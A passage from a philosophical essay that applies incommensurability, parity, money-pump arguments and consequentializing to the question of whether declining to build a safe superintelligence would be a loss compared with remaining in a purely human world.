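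Her best option is to say that nobody can rank the two worlds. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, and it doesn't seem to. Raz concluded that the careers are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) makes the same argument with a lawyer and a philosopher, adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. Chang thinks such things can be "on a par", a fourth way of comparing besides better, worse and equal.

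If H and S are like the two careers, a cure for hay fever wouldn't make S better than H, and forgoing S would be no loss.

Chang and Raz disagree about whether we can compare such things. Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one called Talentlessi. We can easily compare Mozart with Talentlessi. She thinks one small difference in a single respect can't make a comparison impossible, so we must also be able to compare Mozart with Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this exploits the vagueness of "comparable", much as one can seem to prove that a man with no hair isn't bald by removing one hair at a time. Anna doesn't need to settle this, because on either view H is not worse than S.

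### How far the comparison with careers goes

A large enough improvement settles the choice between careers, even though a small one doesn't. A brilliant legal career is better than a career as a terrible clarinettist. Chang accepts that such cases are common and notes that it is hard to find two kinds of thing where no improvement in one would make it better than the other. The philosopher John Broome suggests picturing one career as fixed and lining up versions of the other from dreadful to wonderful. Only the versions in the middle are hard to compare with the fixed career. If a safe superintelligence gave people centuries of healthy life, S might be well past the middle of such a line. So Anna still has to argue that the benefits would be smaller than Bostrom expects, or that the human world is good enough to match them.

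She could also be mistaking ignorance for parity. When two things are hard to compare, one may be better without our knowing which. Chang has two good replies. Someone who tastes coffee and tea and finds that neither tastes better to her can hardly be wrong about that. And a committee that has studied everything two philosophers have written can have positive evidence that neither is more talented. But nobody has experienced life with a superintelligence. Anna is more like a committee that has read one candidate's books and only a publisher's description of the other's. If all she knows is that she can't tell which world is better, she should conclude that forgoing S *might* be an enormous loss.

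Broome thinks hard comparisons are vague, so it is neither true nor false that one thing is better than the other. If he is right about H and S, the claim that forgoing S would be a loss is neither true nor false, but Anna needs it to be false.

Parity is also no argument against building. If H and S are on a par, neither is worse than the other. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that people may choose any option that isn't worse than another, and by this rule they may either build a superintelligence or not. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) likewise find in *Small amendment arguments* that arguments like Raz's need not be a problem for rational choice. Anna could then cast the deciding vote for H for a further reason, such as Ben's promise or the danger that worries Dev, but she couldn't call the people who voted for S mistaken about value.

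Raz has an argument that might make refusal look less optional. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month, and Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. A people might likewise refuse to put a price on governing itself, because naming a price would show that it had already stopped valuing self-government in the right way. But Raz denies that companionship is worth more than money, and thinks that someone who takes the money is choosing a different kind of life, without going against reason. It also matters what refusing would give up. A husband who turned down money to stay with his wife would be admirable, but if he refused to leave her for a month to take their daughter abroad for cancer treatment, we would think he had misunderstood what marriage is for.

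### Refusing superintelligence and then building it late

People who can't rank H and S can also make a series of choices that leaves them worse off by their own standards. Suppose that in 2030 they could have a safe superintelligence, but they can't rank it against the human world, so they turn it down. In 2035 somebody proposes building the same machine. They all think this later version, S−, is worse than S, because some 310 million people will have died in the meantime. But if a small improvement doesn't settle the comparison with H, a small worsening may not either, so they can accept S−. They then have S− when they could have had S. If they kept putting off the decision every five years, they could end up with superintelligence a century late.

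Things can also go wrong in the other direction, since people who have H could build S, then abolish it and return to a human world whose doctors have forgotten how to work without S.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) analyses choices with this structure, which Chang had described earlier. The person choosing is never forced to lose, because she can always turn down the second trade. But Gustafsson argues that if a series of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it must be irrational too, unless the person's beliefs or preferences were irrational to begin with. It is hard to say which choice that would be here, because each looks reasonable when it is made.

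*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay about artificial agents, proposes preventing the loss by never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. People who followed this rule could turn down S in 2030, but they could then never build S−. A refusal they made without thinking H was better would become permanent, even if every voter in 2060 would rather have the cures.

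The rule makes more sense for one person than for a series of generations. Broome points out that a person may change her mind, and that her choices are puzzling only if she hasn't rejected the earlier one. The voters of 2060 never turned anything down, and they are free to think their grandparents were wrong.

Others emphasise commitment. People don't become good clarinettists if they switch to law every few years, and a society that kept building and abolishing superintelligence would get the benefits of neither world. Chang thinks that when our other reasons don't settle a choice, we can create a new reason by committing ourselves to one option. A society that had committed to living without superintelligence would then have a reason to continue. But a society that had committed to building superintelligence would have the same kind of reason, so commitment can't show that either society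 chose the better world.

This problem arises mainly when superintelligence is assumed to be safe. In reality, five more years of research might make a superintelligence less likely to kill everyone, so the late version might be better.

Uncertainty causes a separate problem. Suppose Anna can't rank worlds because she cares about both health and self-government and has no rate for trading one for the other. She scores three worlds on each value, out of ten.

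| World | Health | Self-government |
|---|---|---|
| H, the human world | 4 | 4 |
| S, with a superintelligence | 10 | 2 |
| T, with small independent towns and poor medicine | 2 | 10 |

She doesn't think S or T is better than H. But a coin toss between S and T has an expected score of 6 for health and 6 for self-government, so it seems better than H in both respects. She would then be choosing a gamble even though she knows neither result would be an improvement on H.

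*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that people with enough gaps in their preferences have to give up one of two attractive principles. Under Negative Dominance, we should prefer one gamble to another only if we prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Anna's coin toss violates this principle. Under Independence, if we prefer one thing to another, we should also prefer a chance of it to the same chance of the other, with everything else equal. Having to give up one of these principles is a drawback of saying that nobody can rank H and S, though Anna may reasonably think it less serious than the drawback of saying that self-government is worth an exact number of cures.

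### Rewriting a constraint as a ranking

Ben could try to avoid admitting a loss by counting the broken promise as part of the outcome. Building the dam then leads to a world with a lake and a broken promise, which he ranks below the world with the river. Philosophers call this consequentializing, turning a rule about what to do into a ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of someone who thinks we must keep the Ten Commandments because God wants us to. We could restate this view by ranking every outcome in which a person keeps them above every outcome in which she breaks one. Similarly, someone could rank every world in which we build a superintelligence without people's consent below H.

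The ranking has to depend on who is choosing. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Most people think he should keep his promise, although two broken promises are worse than one. So Abe must rank breaking his own promise as worse than two promises broken by others, while a bystander may rank them the other way. Likewise, a company that refuses to build a superintelligence, even to stop two rivals from building theirs, can rank building its own as the worst outcome. A patient with dementia, who isn't building anything, has no reason to share that ranking, and the company's refusal may still be a terrible loss for her.

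The wrong also has to carry enormous weight. Schroeder notes in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that someone who thinks she may never lie, whatever the benefit, must treat her own lie as infinitely bad. To rank S below H in this way, we would have to think one company's failure to get consent was worse than all the deaths a safe superintelligence would prevent. Ben thought the benefits were larger than the wrong, but that we still had no right to them.

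The rewriting also leaves out his reason. Schroeder cites the philosopher Frances Kamm, who thinks people have a status that forbids harming them in certain ways. Arranging for fewer violations can't give people more of that status, so a ranking that counts violations doesn't capture what she cares about.

Even under the rewritten ranking, something is lost. Ben would have been glad if a landslide had made the lake, since nobody would have broken a promise. He ranks the lake made by a landslide first, the river second and the dam third. He would likewise rank a safe superintelligence that everybody had agreed to first, H second, and one built without consent third. Staying with H is right when agreement is impossible, but people still miss out on the benefits that put the first outcome at the top.

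The philosopher Jamie Dreier thinks that a constraint and its rewritten version are the same view in different notation, like one temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If so, Ben gains nothing by rewriting his constraint, because the loss was already part of the original view. The method is also too easy, because it can be applied even when the loss is obvious. A man who refuses to steal a fortune could use it to rank being honest and poor above being dishonest and rich, but he would still be poor, even though he was right not to steal.

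Consequentializing does have a practical use. The philosopher Seth Lazar uses it to apply decision theory to moral rules when the facts are uncertain. The voter who was unsure about building superintelligence did something similar when she scored a bioconservative constraint at −100. That number helped her choose, but it didn't measure how bad the world would be.

### Writing, vaccines and narrower AI

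In Plato's *Phaedrus*, a king of Egypt refuses to praise the invention of writing because he thinks people who rely on it will stop using their memories. He was partly right, since hardly anyone can now recite an epic. Pope Leo's worry that people will need one another less also applies to writing, because a book can replace a storyteller. If losses like these were enough to make S no better than H, they might also make our world no better than one without writing, which few people believe. A critic of superintelligence can answer that readers still depend on human authors, whereas a machine's advice could replace human advice altogether. This is a good answer about the machine's advice, but it doesn't apply to the medicines the machine develops.

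Vaccines are a harder test for the argument that we should accept what God or nature gives us. In 1722 the clergyman Edmund Massey preached in London that inoculation against smallpox was sinful, because God sends diseases to test or punish people. Today's religious critics of AI mostly reject his view, and Sandel thinks medicine honours nature. But anyone who exempts vaccines from the argument should also exempt the cures a superintelligence would find, which are a large part of what people would lose by not building one. The main remaining dispute would be over ageing, which is natural and kills more people than any infection.

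Some objections apply to much simpler technology than superintelligence, and Sandel accepts this about his own. He told the Pew audience that the average offensive lineman in the Super Bowl weighed 248 pounds in 1972 and 304 in 2004, partly because players ate bags of cheeseburgers. He thought pushing players to eat their way to 400 pounds was questionable in the same way as giving them steroids. The rabbis who ban today's chatbots are similarly consistent. But if an objection applies equally to overeating or to today's chatbots, it doesn't explain why superintelligence in particular should be off limits.

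To condemn superintelligence while welcoming narrower AI, Anna needs something that changes when machines surpass the best human minds at nearly everything. Her best candidate is still that people would no longer make the decisions that matter most. If a machine surpassed people only at biology, we would still run our own politics. We could also do so with a safe superintelligence, so she is predicting that we wouldn't. She may well be right, since people find it hard to ignore advice that has always been good.

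### Whether the ranking changes once a superintelligence exists

Cohen's bias towards existing value would favour a world without superintelligence now, but might favour keeping superintelligence once people had it. Sandel's argument for openness to the unbidden could shift in a similar way. A girl born in 2100 into a world with superintelligence would have had no choice about it. The superintelligence wouldn't be unbidden in the strictest sense, because its makers designed it, but openness to what she hadn't chosen might still lead her to accept it.

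A ranking can depend on who is doing the ranking and still be coherent. Dreier notes that it is fitting for you to prefer your children's safety to my children's, and for me to prefer the reverse. People in H could likewise prefer H while people in S preferred S. But we don't conclude that the world is better when your children are the safe ones. If each generation merely has good reason to cherish the world it grew up in, that explains why we may be reluctant to leave H but doesn't show that H is at least as good as S.

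Ben's constraint doesn't have this problem, because it forbids people from building a superintelligence without consent but implies nothing about whether their grandchildren should keep it.

### Conflicting reasons

Critics of superintelligence can agree that we should leave some things as we find them and still disagree about why. Sandel draws on more than one reason. *The Case Against (Temporal) Perfection* (2004), a blog post about his essay, quotes his remark that people who think their talents are all their own doing "confuse our role with God's". He told the Pew audience that the sense of giftedness is partly religious but that people can also understand it without religion. A believer may value a child's unchosen traits because God chose them, while an atheist who values those traits does so because nobody chose them. They can't both be right, so their agreement is weaker support for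 the view they share than it first seems.

Their reasons also lead them to rank outcomes differently. Suppose a harmless natural virus made everyone slightly less prone to jealousy. Sandel might accept the change, since nobody chose it. Fukuyama would worry that people had also become less able to love. Cohen would have a reason to want the old temperament back, though after a few generations his principle might give people a reason to keep the new one. A believer might wonder whether God had sent the virus. All four could support a treaty against releasing such a virus on purpose, but they would disagree about whether the virus had made the world worse.
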